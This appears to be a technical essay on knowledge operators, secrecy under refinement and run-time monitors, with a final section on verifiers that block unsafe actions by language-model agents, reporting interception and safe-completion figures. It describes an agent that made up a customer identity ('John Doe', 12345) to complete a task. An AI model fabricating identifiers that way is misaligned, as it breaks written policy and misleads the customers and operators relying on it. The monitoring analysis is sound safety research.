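The last program leaks the secret. An acceptable refinement can't leak more than the original, so the first program must already leak it, and wiping the display did not help. Keeping these ordinary rules for rearranging programs therefore requires assuming an observer with perfect recall. By a similar argument, the observer must also be able to see which branch ran.

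Morgan checks that his rule still allows real protocols, since a rule that rejected every refinement would also keep every secret. He derives the dining cryptographers protocol from a specification that reveals only whether one of the diners paid. His rule rejects a variant in which heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, and each diner announces the signed difference between their two coins, plus 1 if they paid. The coins cancel out in the total, so the variant computes the right answer and is a valid refinement in the ordinary sense. But a diner who paid announces 2 if their coins' difference is 1, and this reveals that they paid because the other diners can announce at most 1.

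Alur and colleagues instead require the program to meet two conditions. It must produce only sequences of observations that the specification can also produce. It must also be able to match every execution of the specification, step by step, with one that looks the same to the observer and agrees about the secret. The first condition prevents the problem in the example with w2 and w3, and the second preserves the observer's uncertainty. Existing verification tools can check both conditions, although Alur and colleagues prove that secrecy in their general sense can't be expressed in the logics that standard model checkers support.

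Mantel's *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (2001) proposes refinement operators that preserve certain security properties. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) restricts the scheduler, which resolves the open choices while the system runs. Hoang et al. implemented Morgan's approach in Rodin, a tool for proving refinement steps, and tried it on small examples. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (2024) adapts the approach to a framework in Isabelle and proves that refinement preserves security under a compatibility condition.

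These definitions can give different results for the deletion example. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) models an attacker who guesses a secret bit at random. In that model, a program that copies the secret into the guess is not a valid refinement, but one that always gives the secret the same value is, since a random guess is still right half the time. A service that always makes a backup would therefore be acceptable under this definition but not under Morgan's, where an observer who has read the program doesn't need to guess.

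Before relying on any of these methods, an engineer should find out why the specification leaves a choice open. As Morgan notes, an open choice can mean either that the developers may decide or that nobody can predict what will happen. For example, if the developers may decide whether to make backups, the engineer has to check secrecy again on the finished program.

### What K assumes about the agents

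The overseer in the last example learns that there is a backup only if it knows that the service always makes one. The clause for K assumes this knowledge. Because K ranges over the states reachable in the model, every agent in effect knows the system's complete design. Morgan describes this as knowing all the possible runs without knowing which one is taking place.

The same assumption can make human oversight look better than it is. In variant A, an overseer who sees only a log of deletions knows that each deleted file has a backup. A real overseer with the same log could conclude this only if they also knew that the agent waits for an "ok" report and that reports are never stale.

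To drop the assumption about the agent's rule, we can make the rule part of the state and hide it from the overseer:

| Agent's rule | Worlds where it deletes |
|---|---|
| Delete only on an "ok" report | w1 |
| Delete regardless of the report | w1, w2, w3 |

A deletion in the log is now compatible with four combinations of rule and world. In one of them, a careless agent deletes at w3, where there is no backup, so the overseer no longer knows that a backup exists. The engineer checks the requirement only for the rule the agent actually follows, but lets K range over both rules.

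When checking a secrecy requirement, an engineer can sensibly assume that the observer knows the design, since an intruder may have obtained the source code. If the overseer in the refinement example has read only the specification, it cannot rule out w2 or w3, so the backup stays secret. But it stays secret only until someone tells the overseer how the service works. For a requirement that a person know something, the engineer should assume that the person knows only what they have been told about the system.

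If the agent runs on a language model, even its developers can't write a complete rule for when it deletes files. An engineer can include many candidate rules in the formal model, but the more there are, the less anyone represented in that model knows.

### Monitors with three verdicts

A run-time monitor checks the system while it is running, so it can catch behaviour that nobody put in the model. At any moment it has seen only the beginning of the execution, and perhaps only part of what happened. Bollig therefore defines its verdict by what an observer with the same information knows about whether φ was true at the first moment:

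| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| true | The observer knows that φ was true at the first moment |
| false | The observer knows that φ was false at the first moment |
| ? | The observer knows neither |

In one of Bollig's examples, a system sends the signal p until either an error e or a different signal r occurs, and then sends p forever. The monitor observes p, e and r, and the requirement is that no error occurs. While the monitor has observed only p, the verdict is "?". An error changes the verdict to "false", and r changes it to "true", because the model contains no execution with an error after r.

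The correctness of the verdict "true" therefore depends on the accuracy of the model. If the real system can fail after r, the monitor has returned "true" for an execution that may still fail. The direction rule applies to both definite verdicts because they are claims to knowledge. Behaviours missing from the model can produce a wrong definite verdict, while extra behaviours can only turn a definite verdict into "?".

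The safest choice is to assume that anything might happen next. Some questions then stay open however long the monitor runs, even if it sees everything:

| Requirement | Can a finite history confirm it? | Can a finite history refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| G(delete → backup) | no, the next deletion may break it | yes |
| F report | yes | no, the report may still come |
| G F report: there will always be another report | no | no |

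Adding a deadline helps with the last two. A monitor can refute "a report arrives within 24 hours" if none has arrived after a day, and "a report arrives every 24 hours" after the first day without one.

Even with an accurate model, the observer may never reach a verdict. In the system S4 from the section on observation, a fault always leads to the signal r eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes. In an execution without a fault, the observer sees p forever and can never rule out that a fault has already happened and r has yet to arrive. The verdict on "no fault ever occurs" therefore stays "?" forever. S4 still passes the diagnosis check, which requires only that the observer find out about faults that do occur.

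A monitor for G(delete → K_agent backup) has a further problem, because a single execution doesn't show what else the agent considers possible. If the agent deletes a file that has no backup, the requirement has failed. If there is a backup, the verdict also depends on whether the agent could have been in the same local state without one.

Logs of earlier executions can show that an agent does not know something, but they can't show that it does, because they may omit some of the system's possible behaviours. Suppose an agent deletes a file on an "ok" report. If last month's log contains the same local state without a backup, the agent didn't know that there was a backup. Even a thousand logs in which every "ok" report came with a backup would not prove that it knew. Logs can therefore refute a requirement that an agent know something, whereas they can confirm a requirement that an observer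 not know a secret. One matching log without the secret is enough to confirm it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the observer knew.

### Blocking unsafe actions by language-model agents

A monitor can also intervene, for example by blocking an action before the agent carries it out. Dantas and colleagues, whose survey was cited earlier for its translation figures, also review this kind of enforcement. They define safety properties as formulas of linear temporal logic or of two related logics for branching and probabilistic futures, none of which has operators for knowledge or belief. A typical rule requires authentication before data access, and a monitor can check this rule on a single execution.

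The survey's most striking result about enforcement is that a verifier can catch 94% of an agent's unsafe actions without making its work safe. In most settings, the agents still completed less than 5% of their tasks without a violation. Both figures come from a single study by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), *The Verifier Tax*, which used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with written policies. The study covered 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted each task three times in each of three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 attempts:

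- The model acts directly.
- The model plans, acts and checks its own proposed actions, using separate prompts for the three roles.
- The checking prompt also contains the policy rules.

The verifier in this study was therefore a prompted language model and did not evaluate temporal formulas. If it rejected an action, the agent could revise it, but after three rejections in a row the last proposal went through. A task counted as completed if the final database matched the reference, and as safe if an automatic audit of the log found no violations. The table compares the first and last set-ups:

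| Model and tasks | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with policy verifier | Completed safely with policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The highest interception rate in the study was 94%, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. Even with a high rate, a task can still be unsafe, because it takes only one missed violation.

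The rates of safe completion were already close to zero without a verifier, and with the policy verifier they stayed the same or rose slightly in all four cases, so the blocking did not cause the low rates. These figures don't support the survey's summary of the finding, "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely. Both verifier set-ups used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the model acting directly.

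Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low", the lowest of four levels, meaning further studies are likely to give substantially different figures. No one has replicated the finding, and both models are far weaker than current ones.

Many of the violations involved made-up identifiers. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task. No verifier was running, so the agent was not trying to get around a block. The run would have satisfied a temporal rule that an identity lookup must come before any change to an order, but it would have violated a requirement that the agent *know* who the customer is, because a different customer could have said exactly the same things. Sah and colleagues propose checking that each identifier the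 agent uses appeared in an earlier tool result. This would have blocked the invented name and postcode without evaluating K.

The survey also reports more encouraging results for Agent-C, which uses a solver to enforce temporal rules while the model is writing a tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one blocked. In airline and retail tasks, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The models and the measures of success differ from those in *The Verifier Tax*, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to the method. The survey also gives "Very Low" certainty to the claim that such enforcement achieves full compliance.

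A monitor can enforce a rule about facts without giving the agent knowledge of those facts. Suppose that in the four-world model, a monitor inspects the backup store and blocks the agent from deleting any file that has no backup. The agent tries to delete at w1 and w4, where the report reads "ok", and the monitor stops it at w4. G(delete → backup) now holds, but G(delete → K_agent backup) still fails at w1, because the agent can't tell w1 from w4. The monitor is enough if the requirement is meant to protect files. If the agent has to know that the backup exists, the monitor should send it the result of the check before the deletion, and the backup must stay in place until then.
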